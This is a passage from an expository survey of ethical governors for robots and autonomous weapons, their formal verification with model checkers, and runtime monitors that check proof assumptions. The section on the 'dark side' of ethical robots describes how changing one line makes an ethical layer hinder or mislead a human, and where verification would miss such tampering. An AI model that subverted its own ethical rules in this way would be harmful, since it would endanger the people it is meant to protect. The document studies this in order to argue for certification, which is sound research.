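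People who surrender are also a hard case, because the branch of Arkin's governor that protects them works only if the perception system detects the surrender. Marchant, Allenby and colleagues describe the first documented surrender to a drone in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*. During the 1991 Gulf War, several Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island raised makeshift white flags to an unarmed Pioneer aircraft that was spotting for a battleship's guns. People watching through the drone's cameras could understand the flags. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has written about whether an autonomous weapon could recognise surrender on its own, a question he says the literature had almost ignored.

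These objections are strongest for wars fought among civilians, which Arkin rules out as a near-term use. He has in mind wars between states and tightly limited tasks, where the robot would meet fewer people who could be either civilians or combatants. If armies kept to those limits, much of the disagreement over distinction would disappear, but Human Rights Watch and Sharkey have little reason to assume they would.

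### Weighing lives against military advantage

Sharkey and Suchman divide the problem of proportionality into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part is choosing the weapon and aim point that cause the least collateral damage once someone has decided to attack. The hard part is deciding whether to attack at all, which depends on what the strike would achieve, whether it would turn the local population against the attackers, and other questions that nobody can list in full. They call this decision a qualitative judgement and want an accountable commander to make it.

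Arkin's governor uses a search for the easy part and a table of permitted collateral damage for the hard part. A defender could reply that a person still makes the hard judgement by filling in the table and rating the target before the mission.

That reply works as long as the facts behind the rating hold. A convoy may deserve a high rating in the morning, while it is carrying shells to the front, and a low one in the afternoon, after its crews have heard of a ceasefire. The governor would still apply the morning's rating. This resembles a violated assumption in a proof, and the governor has no monitor to check the assumptions behind its table.

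In his chapter of a collection published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin acknowledges that ethical rules are hard to program because they are abstract, their conditions are imprecise, and they often conflict in particular cases. He thought that ethical software of this kind was probably a decade or two away from use in battle.

Sharkey and Suchman also accept that human commanders often get proportionality wrong, but they conclude, unlike Arkin, that the money should go to training, closer monitoring and greater accountability for soldiers. Comparing how people and machines judge the same realistic cases would decide between the two positions, but nobody has done it.

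### Matthias on the governor as a concept

The philosopher Andreas Matthias objects to the idea of an ethical governor itself. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argues that the comparison with a steam engine's governor hides a conflict of interest. The owner of an engine wants its governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. But an army designs and operates its own ethical governor, and it may gain from an attack that the governor blocks. Matthias concludes that effective control is impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

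"Impossible" seems too strong, because armies have their own reasons to prevent atrocities. Arkin mentions that the My Lai massacre damaged public support and troop morale during the Vietnam War. But Matthias is right that an army cannot be a neutral judge of its own rules. In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012), an interview by Reisener and Lehr, he adds that impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy, which no army wants. He would have independent outsiders build the moral software and let the public inspect it. He also asks who guarantees that the machine follows its rules when the code is secret.

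Formal methods could answer part of that last question. In his UN chapter, Arkin calls formal verification crucial and cites Dennis and colleagues. People outside the army would still need to see the rules and check the proof.

Matthias's article also criticises the governor as a model of moral behaviour. An engine's governor uses negative feedback to push the speed back towards a set value. Matthias argues that moral conduct does not consist of correcting deviations from a "reference ethical action". This objection applies more to the metaphor than to Arkin's mechanism, which has no reference action to steer towards.

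Matthias's point about conscience is harder to answer. Soldiers sometimes refuse an order that is legal under their own side's rules but wrong. Matthias cites people who disobeyed in Nazi Germany and soldiers who would not fire on protesters during the Arab Spring. A governor can also refuse an order, but only by applying rules that its own side's authorities have loaded. Two-key authorisation for changes to the stored laws of war may stop a rogue officer, but it does not stop a government that holds both keys.

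Matthias also accuses Arkin of confusing laws, rules of engagement and morality. In the interview he uses the rules for Kosovo, which Arkin reproduces in his book, to argue that rules of engagement are a poor moral guide. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects. Another makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets, which, as Matthias reads it, would include airliners. The governor could handle this contradiction if programmers entered the first rule as a prohibition and the second as an obligation. The prohibition would then override the obligation and protect the airliner, provided that the robot had identified it as an airliner. An automated check before the mission could also find such conflicts. But a person, not the software, has to make the moral or legal decision about which rule takes precedence.

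### Who answers for a permitted killing

Suppose the governor permits the strike on the convoy in Arkin's test scenario, and the people in the nearby taxi die. Arkin holds that a robot has no moral agency, so a human must always bear responsibility, as with any other weapon. Depending on who broke the law, the responsible person could be a soldier, a commander, a policymaker, an industrialist or a scientist.

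Sparrow doubts that the responsibility can be fairly placed anywhere. As Marchant and colleagues summarise his argument, the candidates are the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and each choice has serious difficulties. They also report the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that nobody can meaningfully punish a robot, because deterrence and rehabilitation do not apply to it. Sharkey lists more people who might answer for a mishap, from the manufacturer to the generals and even the enemy. Sharkey and Suchman consider it morally indefensible to deploy a weapon without a clear chain of accountability.

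Matthias accepts that sometimes no person can justly be blamed. A manufacturer may test a self-driving car thoroughly and still fail to foresee the situation in which it causes harm. In civil law, he suggests, courts could use a legal fiction to treat the car as responsible and have its insurance pay. He does not think that would work in criminal law, because machines are unlikely to be capable of guilt in the near future, so on his view there may be deaths for which nobody is guilty.

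Arkin's account works well enough for the taxi, because the governor did what it was designed to do and people chose the rules and the level of harm it allowed. The account is less convincing when the robot misidentifies a target. If the robot mistakes an ambulance for a military truck, the operator accepted a rule about trucks, the programmer may have had no reason to expect the error, and the commander may have relied on good test results. A log of the governor's evidence would help investigators find the cause but would not settle who deserves the blame.

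Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of some killer robots within just war theory, the tradition behind much of the law of war. They argue that the decisive issue is whether the technology distributes risk fairly, rather than who is responsible for the killings. Even if they are right, a court would still face the practical problem of assigning responsibility.

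### Measuring readiness before deployment

Arkin has since turned to how to test an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote with Wagner, Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman, proposes a score called an autonomous readiness level. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, funds the work under a programme to develop measures of how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready a system is to perform it. Skinner and Hoffman work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

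The method starts from the claim that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove that directly, so the team breaks it into claims about the Defense Department's five principles for responsible AI, and then into smaller claims until each one concerns something observable in a test. They store the claims in a graph that links them to evidence.

For each principle, the weapon receives a number for legal compliance. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, and one means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum, though the paper does not explain what the percentage measures. A letter may follow the number to indicate ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. An A, for example, means the weapon acts to reduce civilian harm even where the law would permit more.

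Three things determine the score:

- the ethical difficulty of the task, which the team rates before any simulation;
- the ethical capability of the weapon, which they also rate in advance from evidence such as its design and testing records;
- its ethical activity, which they rate from its behaviour in many simulated variants of the mission.

In the separate letter, Arkin and colleagues concede to Matthias that the law does not cover every ethical concern. They give the example of child soldiers, whom it may be lawful to shoot in self-defence even when another course of action is available.

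The paper describes a plan and reports no test results. Its one worked example is the convoy scenario from the original governor. Running many variants would be a real advance, particularly if some included a wrong map or an unmarked hospital. But the score only describes how a weapon behaved in simulation and does not block anything in the field, and the minimum for the whole scale is still a lawyer's judgement.

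### US policy and the UN talks

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Blog of the APA's *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare* (2020) quotes the older version's requirement for "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation", along with realistic testing, and remarks that opponents of the weapons found this not at all reassuring. The 2023 version keeps that requirement. Most weapons that select and attack targets without further human action also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the department can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

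The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force when the weapon is used. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request an operator's input before continuing.

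That last requirement is a runtime constraint, and a monitor can check much of it with a clock and a position sensor. Arkin's UN chapter describes similar constraints that researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School tested to keep an unmanned undersea vehicle out of forbidden areas during a search. The directive leaves people to judge whether each attack complies with the laws of war, and does not require a component like Arkin's governor to check this.

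Article 36 of the 1977 protocol also obliges its parties to examine, before a new weapon is used, whether it would be lawful. The United States is not a party but has had formal reviews since 1947, according to a report reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the outcome, so these reviews do little to meet Matthias's demand for outside inspection.

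Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. By the end of 2025 they had produced agreed principles and a draft text but no treaty. The expert group was asked to draw up elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding, in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026.

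In its 2023 report, the expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A state could do this through orders to the crew, a geographical lock in the weapon's software or a full ethical governor. Neither that report nor the US directive requires a governor.

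## A robot that simulates the consequences of its actions

Arkin's governor can stop an attack, but it mainly vetoes actions, so it can't help someone who is about to walk into a hole. To help, the robot has to do something outside its task. Winfield, Blum and Liu built a consequence engine that can make it do so (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). The engine simulates each action open to the robot, predicts what would happen to the robot and to any person nearby, and picks out the actions that are least dangerous for the person.

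Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, thought until 2014 that nobody could build an ethical robot. He recalls in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) that he changed his mind partly because the main component, a simulator, already existed. Engineers routinely test robot software in a simulator before running it on a real machine, and the same kind of simulator could run while the robot was working.

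### Scoring each action

In every cycle, the engine takes the current positions of the robot and the people around it. It simulates the robot's possible next actions one at a time, using a model of the surroundings, a copy of the robot's control software and a model of how the people move. It scores each action separately for the robot and the person: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

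In the example that Winfield and colleagues give, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | the robot is safe, the person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | the robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the robot is safe, the person falls |

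If every action has the same score for the person, the engine allows the actions that are safe for the robot, and the robot continues its task. This includes the case where every action scores 10 for the person, meaning the robot cannot save them. If the person's scores differ, the engine allows only the actions with the lowest score for the person. In this example, only "ahead right" remains, so the robot moves into the person's path and risks a bump.

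Winfield and colleagues point out that this resembles the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbids a robot from injuring a human or letting one come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

### One person in danger, then two

The team tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second e-puck stood in for the human. It drove straight at the hole, which it could not sense, but steered away from obstacles, so the first robot could divert it by getting in its path. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, and the simulator ran on a laptop because the e-puck's own computer was too small. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in the half second between decisions it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to look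 ten seconds ahead for each of 30 actions.

The robot avoided the hole every time it was alone. When one other robot, standing in for a human, was in danger, the first robot left its route, diverted the other in every run and then went on to its goal.

The team then added a second "human", the same distance from the hole as the first. The robot rescued one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014).

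In those 14 runs the robot had time to reach one of the "humans", but it set off towards one, turned towards the other, and arrived too late for either. Winfield calls this "dithering". The engine runs new simulations every half second and keeps no record of its last choice. Simulating this often helps because the engine assumes that a person will keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, and new simulations correct the error as the robot gets closer. When the robot did save someone, a chance difference had usually determined which "human" it went to, for example because one of the other robots had started slightly earlier.

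Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought it should rest on ethics rather than engineering. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one person over another, but a weaker reason to leave out a rule that the robot should finish the rescue it has started. Such a rule would express no view about whose life matters more, and it would probably have saved someone in many of the 14 runs.

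### Rebuilding the engine for a model checker

The trials could not show that the engine always picks the least harmful action. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) set out to prove this with AJPF, the model checker for BDI agents. They first had to rewrite the engine, because AJPF checks Java programs and the original was written in Python and tightly integrated with the rest of the robot's control system.

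The original also applied the simple rule only indirectly. On the e-pucks, the engine scored each action by a weighted total of progress towards the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the "humans" and closeness to them, and the robot took the action with the best score. With badly chosen weights, progress towards the goal could outweigh a person's safety.

The new version filters the actions instead. The designer lists the actors in order of priority, here humans and then the robot, and assigns a severity to each kind of outcome. For an actor *h* and an action *a*, let S*ₕ*(*a*) be the total severity of the outcomes predicted for *h*. From a set of actions A, the filter for *h* keeps

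F*ₕ*(A) = { *a* ∈ A : S*ₕ*(*a*) ≤ S*ₕ*(*a′*) for every *a′* ∈ A },

which is the set of actions that do *h* the least harm. The engine applies the filter for humans first and then applies the filter for the robot to whatever is left. Among the survivors, the robot takes the action that brings it closest to its goal. In the example with the hole, the first filter leaves only "ahead right". With nobody nearby, it would keep all four actions, and the second filter would then keep "ahead left" and "stand still".

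No benefit to the robot can now outweigh extra harm to a human. However, the engine adds up the scores of all humans as if they were one actor. With the scores from the e-puck paper, three low-speed collisions total 12 and one fall scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall into the hole to spare three others a low-speed collision. The BDI aircraft's ethical policy avoids this by comparing the most serious violations first.

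### Results on a five-by-five grid

Because a model checker needs a finite number of situations, Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The team used AJPF to prove that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and the human in danger. The robot moves in a straight line, so it would have fallen in before reaching the human. They did prove a conditional theorem, which Dennis (2023) paraphrases in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*: if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger, the human does not fall.

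To find out how often someone falls anyway, the team exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never fell, but the second fell with probability 0.71875, or 23 times in 32. This happened because the robot's first move was always to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal in one move, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. Dennis (2014) recorded this problem in her development log and suggested adapting the scenario to avoid it. The published scenario still has the problem, and the paper notes that a random choice among equally good squares would have changed the outcome.

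The probabilities are correct for the grid but predict the e-puck results poorly. At least one human survived in every run on the grid and both survived in about 28%, whereas in the arena at least one survived in 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the coarse grid, which the robot could cross in a single step, so changing direction took no time. As a result, the worst outcome of the real trials, in which the robot saved nobody, has probability zero in the model.

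### Checking the engine on its own

The team also checked the engine without any model of the surroundings. They gave it four abstract actions and had the verification program, AJPF, generate the predictions that would normally come from the simulator. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible predictions for one action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and AJPF covered every one.

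Write fall(*a*) for the prediction that action *a* ends with the human in the hole. With the belief operator B now referring to the engine's beliefs, the main theorem is

□( B selected(a₁) ∧ B fall(a₁) → B fall(a₂) ∧ B fall(a₃) ∧ B fall(a₄) ).

If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every alternative. Under a companion theorem, if it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, it predicts that every alternative would put the robot or the human in the hole, or involve the human in a collision.

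Unlike the results on the grid, these theorems do not depend on how the humans move. They cover every combination of predictions the simulator can give the engine, so they hold whatever the surroundings are like. A slippery floor or a moving hole may change the predictions but cannot change how the engine chooses between them.

For the same reason, the theorems don't establish whether the predictions are accurate, a limit they share with the earlier proofs about an agent's beliefs. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge of the hole, the theorems still hold, but the robot carries on with its task and the person falls.

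The engine also evaluates only one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect when a move that is harmless in itself will leave only bad options afterwards. The grid robot's first move to the far corner was such a move.

The main theorem has a short proof by hand. If an alternative kept the human out of the hole, its score for the human would be at most 4. The selected action scores at least 10, so the filter would have removed the selected action. This argument works for any number of actions, and the model checker adds evidence that the program follows the rule. But both proofs assume at most one human collision per action. With three humans, an alternative could score 12 without anyone falling, and the theorem would fail. The AJPF proof uses no model of the outside world, but it still makes assumptions about the form of its inputs. AJPF tried only predictions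 with at most one collision for the human, so it could not discover this failure.

### A verified layer on a humanoid robot

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield moved the idea from wheeled robots to humanoid ones in *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), which reports four experiments with a separate "ethical layer" added to the robot's controller. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the layer's decision-making component as a BDI program and verified it.

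Their layer sits between the software that proposes tasks and the software that turns a task into movements. It first simulates the proposed tasks. If all of them would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points on the human's predicted path where the robot could step in. The decision module then compares all the options, and an "ethical black box" logs the data and the reasoning for later investigators. The team wrote the module in ordinary Python with their own library for BDI rules, and a program translates those rules for AJPF, whereas in 2015 people had rewritten the engine by hand.

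The decision module compares tasks first by how far the human ends up from danger, then by how close the robot gets to where a human has ordered it to go, and finally by how far the robot stays from danger. This order follows Asimov's three laws, which the team used as a familiar test case but did not recommend. Each comparison has a threshold. In most of the experiments, if two tasks both kept the human at least 1.5 metres from danger, the module treated them as equally good for the human and moved on to the next comparison.

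The experiments used two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, in an arena with one dangerous object and one safe one. One NAO played the human and walked at about 2 centimetres per second. The ethical robot walked twice as fast and reconsidered its choice about once a second.

| Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal is the dangerous object, and the human stands still | went to the safe object instead |
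| The human orders it to the dangerous object and stands still | obeyed |
| The human walks towards the dangerous object | intercepted the human, then went to the safe object |
| The human orders it to the dangerous object and also walks there | intercepted the human, then obeyed |
| The human walks towards danger, and an extra rule favours arriving early at the meeting point | waited in the human's path, nearer the danger |

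In the third situation the simulated walking times were wrong, so the robot reached the human from the side, but because it kept replanning, it still arrived in time. The robot was never tested with two humans in danger, the case in which the e-puck had failed in 14 of 33 runs. Bremner and colleagues describe one representative trial for each situation and give no failure rates, so the experiments show that the mechanism works but not how reliably.

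### How far the verification reached

For the proof, Bremner and colleagues again had AJPF supply every possible input. The inputs this time were comparison results, such as "task 1 is better than task 2 for the human's safety". They proved one property for each of Asimov's laws. The first is that when the module has chosen a task, no other task is better for the human's safety. The printed formula reverses the two tasks and would be false of a working module, but the accompanying text gives the intended meaning.

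With two tasks to choose from, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states, but with three, the team gave up after a week. They also tried to prove that the module eventually chooses a task, and AJPF quickly found a counterexample. AJPF tried every combination of inputs, including impossible ones in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1. In that case no task is best, so the module chooses none.

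The team therefore ruled out such circles by assumption. All the proofs then succeeded for three tasks, with 1,708,076 states, and each of the three laws took 64 to 76 hours to prove. The team also proved informally that the real comparisons satisfy the assumptions, given some basic facts about objects in space, and suggested that a monitor could check such assumptions while the robot runs.

Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But in the rescue experiments the module compared five options (the two objects and the three meeting points). The result very probably extends to five, since the module always compares options in pairs, but AJPF did not verify that case. AJPF also checked a translation of the Python program rather than the program itself, and the team recommends building a model checker that works on Python directly.

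### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily someone could turn an ethical layer against the people it is meant to protect. They based their experiment on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two buttons on the floor stood in for the cups, one NAO robot played the human, and another played an assistant that knew the right button. The assistant could stay still, walk to either button or point to either one. Its ethical layer predicted where each of these five actions would leave both robots.

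It scored a predicted position by its distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 on the wrong button and nearly 1 a metre away. Write q_human and q_robot for the scores of the two robots' positions. The experimenters changed only the line that decides which score the assistant maximises:

- **Ethical, q_human:** the assistant pointed to the right button when the human headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing.
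- **Competitive, q_robot:** it went to the right button itself and got in the human's way.
- **Aggressive, −q_human:** it pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one, and otherwise did nothing.

Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming someone both require predicting what that person will do. In the first version of the article (2016), they still advocated ethical robots, provided that laws and regulators prevented misuse. By 2018, the result had given them serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. Winfield confirms in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* that he had changed his mind in two years.

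They worry about dishonest manufacturers, user-adjustable settings and, above all, hackers. An ethical layer concentrates the robot's conduct in a few rules, which they think makes the robot uniquely easy to turn into a weapon. That may overstate the difference, because a driverless car without an ethical layer still has to predict where pedestrians will go and avoid them, and an attacker who could reverse that part of its software would not need an ethical layer. But they are right that a small, separate module with readable rules is a convenient target. Verification calls for the same features, so making a layer easier to check can also make it easier to subvert.

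A certificate based on a proof therefore has to identify the exact code and settings that the proof covers. If someone reversed the rule in Bremner and colleagues' module that puts human safety first, rerunning AJPF should produce a counterexample. AJPF would not detect a reversal of the calculation that determines which task is safer, because the proof takes the results of that calculation as inputs. It would also miss a change that set the threshold for human safety to zero. Every task would then count as safe enough for the human and the planner would never look for a rescue, but all three properties would still hold.

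Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, accept that nobody is likely to fully verify a complex robot. They propose treating proofs about its core parts as evidence, recording clearly what the proofs cover, and leaving regulators, manufacturers or users to judge the remaining risk. Regulators would need to be able to read the robot's ethical rules, perhaps in a standard format, and the rules would have to be protected from hackers. At the time, regulators had no standard to check the rules against.

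Certification would also have to continue after the sale, since an update or an intruder can change the layer at any time. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that the robot could authenticate its rules with a secure server, though they doubt this would stop a determined attacker who had stolen the keys. In the 2016 version, a failed check disables the robot. In the 2018 version, it disables only the ethical rules, and the robot keeps running. A robot that people rely on for rescue would then no longer protect them, so the certificate would also have to cover what happens after a failed check.

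## One set of assumptions for both the model checker and the monitor

Bremner and colleagues suggested that a monitor could check the assumptions behind their proofs about the humanoid robot while the robot runs. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues had already built such a system in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018). An engineer writes the assumptions about the environment once, and software generates from them both the environment model that AJPF uses for the proof and a monitor that runs alongside the finished system. The monitor checks whether the environment still behaves as assumed in the proof. An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, whether or not the agent has done anything wrong.

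Hinrichs, Sistla and Zuck set out the general logic in *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest* (2014). Let β be the property the engineer wants and α the assumption. The model checker proves α → β before deployment, and the monitor checks α during the run. If α holds throughout the run, β holds too. If α fails, β may still hold, but the proof no longer guarantees it. The assumption has to be a safety property, because otherwise the monitor could not detect its violation. It should also be easier to monitor than β, or the engineer might as well monitor β directly. But β can be anything a model checker can prove, including a liveness property.

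Their worked example is an algorithm that keeps programs from using a shared resource at the same time. They proved that, however many programs are running, no two use the resource at once as long as no more than two are competing for it. A monitor then only has to count the competing programs. If a third starts competing, the system can switch on a direct check for collisions. It is better to leave that check off the rest of the time, because a detector for similar faults in Java programs could slow them tenfold or more.

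### Trace expressions

Ferrando and colleagues write the assumptions as trace expressions, a notation that some of them had developed earlier for runtime verification. A trace expression states which events may come next and, for each of them, which expression applies afterwards. A colon joins an event to what follows it, and ∨ means "or". Take the assumption that a driver presses the accelerator only when it is safe to do so. It needs three expressions:

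- Hazard = (*safe* : Clear) ∨ (*unsafe* : Hazard) ∨ (*pedal up* : Hazard)
- Clear = (*pedal down* : Accelerating) ∨ (*unsafe* : Hazard) ∨ (*safe* : Clear) ∨ (*pedal up* : Clear)
- Accelerating = (*pedal up* : Clear) ∨ (*pedal down* : Accelerating) ∨ (*safe* : Accelerating)

The monitor starts with Hazard. Suppose the events are *safe*, *pedal down*, *pedal up*, *unsafe* and *pedal down*. The first four take the monitor to Clear, Accelerating, Clear and back to Hazard. Hazard has no branch for *pedal down*, so the fifth event raises an alarm.

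Other operators combine expressions that must all hold, interleave independent ones, and filter out irrelevant events. The notation can also describe patterns that ordinary temporal logic cannot, such as a rover that must drop off exactly as many samples as it has collected, though the experiments did not use such patterns.

Readers of the first papers found trace expressions promising but hard to use. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) therefore added a small language for assumptions that reads almost like English, and a compiler that translates it into trace expressions. The language has three kinds of constraint. A *when* constraint means that the agent has one belief only while it has another, a *before* constraint orders two events, and a *cause* constraint means that an action always produces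 a certain belief.

For the proof, the software works out which combinations of perceptions the constraints allow, and AJPF branches only over those. At runtime, the software layer between the sensors and the agent reports to the monitor each belief it adds or removes and each action the agent takes.

### Cruise control with and without assumptions

The main test case is a BDI agent that controls a car's speed. It can perceive four things: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating and that the driver is braking. The agent tries to reach the speed limit. It accelerates when this is safe and the driver is touching neither pedal, and it brakes when conditions stop being safe.

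Without assumptions, the model checker has to try all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of perceptions at every step. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) assumed that the driver never brakes and accelerates together, and accelerates only when it is safe. The table shows how many combinations remain.

| Driver's pedals | No assumptions | Never both pedals | Also accelerates only when safe |
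|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Brake only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Accelerator only | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 10 |

The reduction from 16 to 10 compounds with each step, so over five steps it cuts the number of possible input sequences from more than a million to 100,000.

The property to prove was □(B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking)), which means that from the moment the car believes it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. No monitor could reach a verdict on this property, or on the rule that every fall is eventually followed by an alert. The assumptions are much easier to monitor, since a single event can violate one.

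This arrangement gives a limited guarantee, because the property is about what happens eventually and so depends on the assumptions continuing to hold. If the monitor has reported no violations, the assumptions have held so far, but the car is not guaranteed to brake if the driver violates one of them a minute from now.

The group published figures from three versions of the experiment. The set-ups differed, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

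| Version | Assumptions | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, short paper | never both pedals; accelerates only when safe | 949 states, 18:55 minutes | 355 states, 4:45 minutes |
| 2018, full paper | the same | 4,906 states, 32:17 minutes | 1,677 states, 8:22 minutes |
| 2021 | accelerates only when safe; accelerates before the car reaches the speed limit | 7,378 states, 12:07 minutes | 2,947 states, 4:33 minutes |

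In every version, the assumptions removed at least 60% of the states. Without the assumptions, the generated environment gave the same number of states as one the team had written by hand. This is some evidence that the translation works, though the team had not proved that the generated environment always matches the trace expression.

One of the 2021 assumptions, that the *driver* must accelerate before the car can reach the speed limit, looks wrong. Ferrando and colleagues justify it by saying that a car has to accelerate to get there, but the agent exists to accelerate the car by itself. The monitor would raise an alarm about normal behaviour the first time the car reached the limit without the driver touching the pedal. A *before* constraint can also refer to the agent's own action, so the language could have expressed what they seem to have meant. Part of the saving in the last row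 comes from ruling out these normal runs, so a corrected assumption might save less.

The method is good at exposing this kind of mistake. A model checker would accept the assumption, but a test drive with the monitor attached would quickly reveal the error.

### A program that is safe only if the driver is careful

In the experiments so far, the assumptions only saved time, since AJPF could also prove the property without them. Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program so that the proof depended on the assumptions. The original agent ignores the accelerator pedal when conditions are unsafe, and brakes even if the driver is trying to speed up. Many people think an autonomous car should not override its driver, so the team removed both restrictions.

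Without assumptions, the new program fails the check because the car never brakes if the driver keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions. If we assume that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, AJPF proves the property. Both results are correct, but the assumption excludes the behaviour that makes the new program dangerous.

The team ran the program in a motorway simulator and caused a crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged an error as the unsafe acceleration happened. The message included the event and the state of the trace expression, which corresponds to Hazard in the example above, so an engineer reading the log could tell which assumption had failed and when.

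Even a careful driver could set off this alarm, and the assumption, read literally, is false on most journeys. The Accelerating expression does not permit the event *unsafe*, so if a lorry ahead brakes while the driver is speeding up, the monitor raises an alarm before the driver has had time to lift a foot off the accelerator.

Ferrando and colleagues recommend running the monitor during testing to find such problems. The developer corrects the assumption, repeats the proof and tests again until the alarms stop. A more realistic assumption here might be that the driver releases the pedal within two seconds of conditions becoming unsafe. AJPF would then have to consider cases in which the road is unsafe and the pedal is still down, so the check would take longer. Weaker assumptions generally produce fewer alarms but leave more states to search, so a developer with limited computer memory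 has a reason to keep an assumption that is too strong.

A smaller problem comes from the order in which the monitor receives events. The model checker gives the agent a set of perceptions all at once, while the monitor handles them one at a time. Suppose the driver releases the pedal just as conditions become unsafe. The monitor accepts the trace if *pedal up* arrives first but raises an alarm if *unsafe* arrives first, even though the proof covered the combined change.

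### A rover too complex to check without assumptions

The second test case was a simulation in which NASA's Curiosity rover patrolled four points on Mars while opening and closing its camera mast and arm. Its agent has eight possible perceptions, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Two assumptions rule out the mast or the arm being both open and closed, which leaves 144. Three more require that the wheels, mast and arm each be ready before the rover can complete a movement. The last four are that commands to open or close the mast or the arm always work.

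The property concerned one leg of the rover's patrol. Whenever the agent believes that it is patrolling the first point with its mast open and its arm closed, it must eventually believe that it is patrolling the second point with the mast closed and the arm open. Without assumptions, AJPF ran out of memory and crashed. With them, it finished in 51 seconds after searching 10,438 states, but the resulting proof holds only if the assumptions do.

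The assumption that commands always work is false of real machinery, so the team made the simulated mast fail to open. After the command, the monitor would accept only the belief that the mast was open, but that belief never arrived. The monitor raised the alarm when the agent issued its next command, to turn the wheels.

The delay was harmless for a slow rover with a stuck mast, but the same delay could occur with any action that fails silently. The monitor has no clock and reacts only to events, so it cannot tell a jammed mast from one that is still opening. If the agent had waited for the mast before doing anything else, the monitor might never have raised an alarm. A deadline would solve this, as it did for the care robot's call to the nurse. Some members of the team had already helped to add timing to trace expressions in separate work.

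The monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 1.5 centimetres in 0.5 milliseconds. The time per event did not rise over traces of up to 500 events, and memory use was almost the same with and without the monitor. This is because the trace expressions that the compiler produces never grow as events arrive, unlike some of the rewritten rules described by Amjad and colleagues. Any dangerous delay would come from the time a violation takes to show up in the events.

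### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

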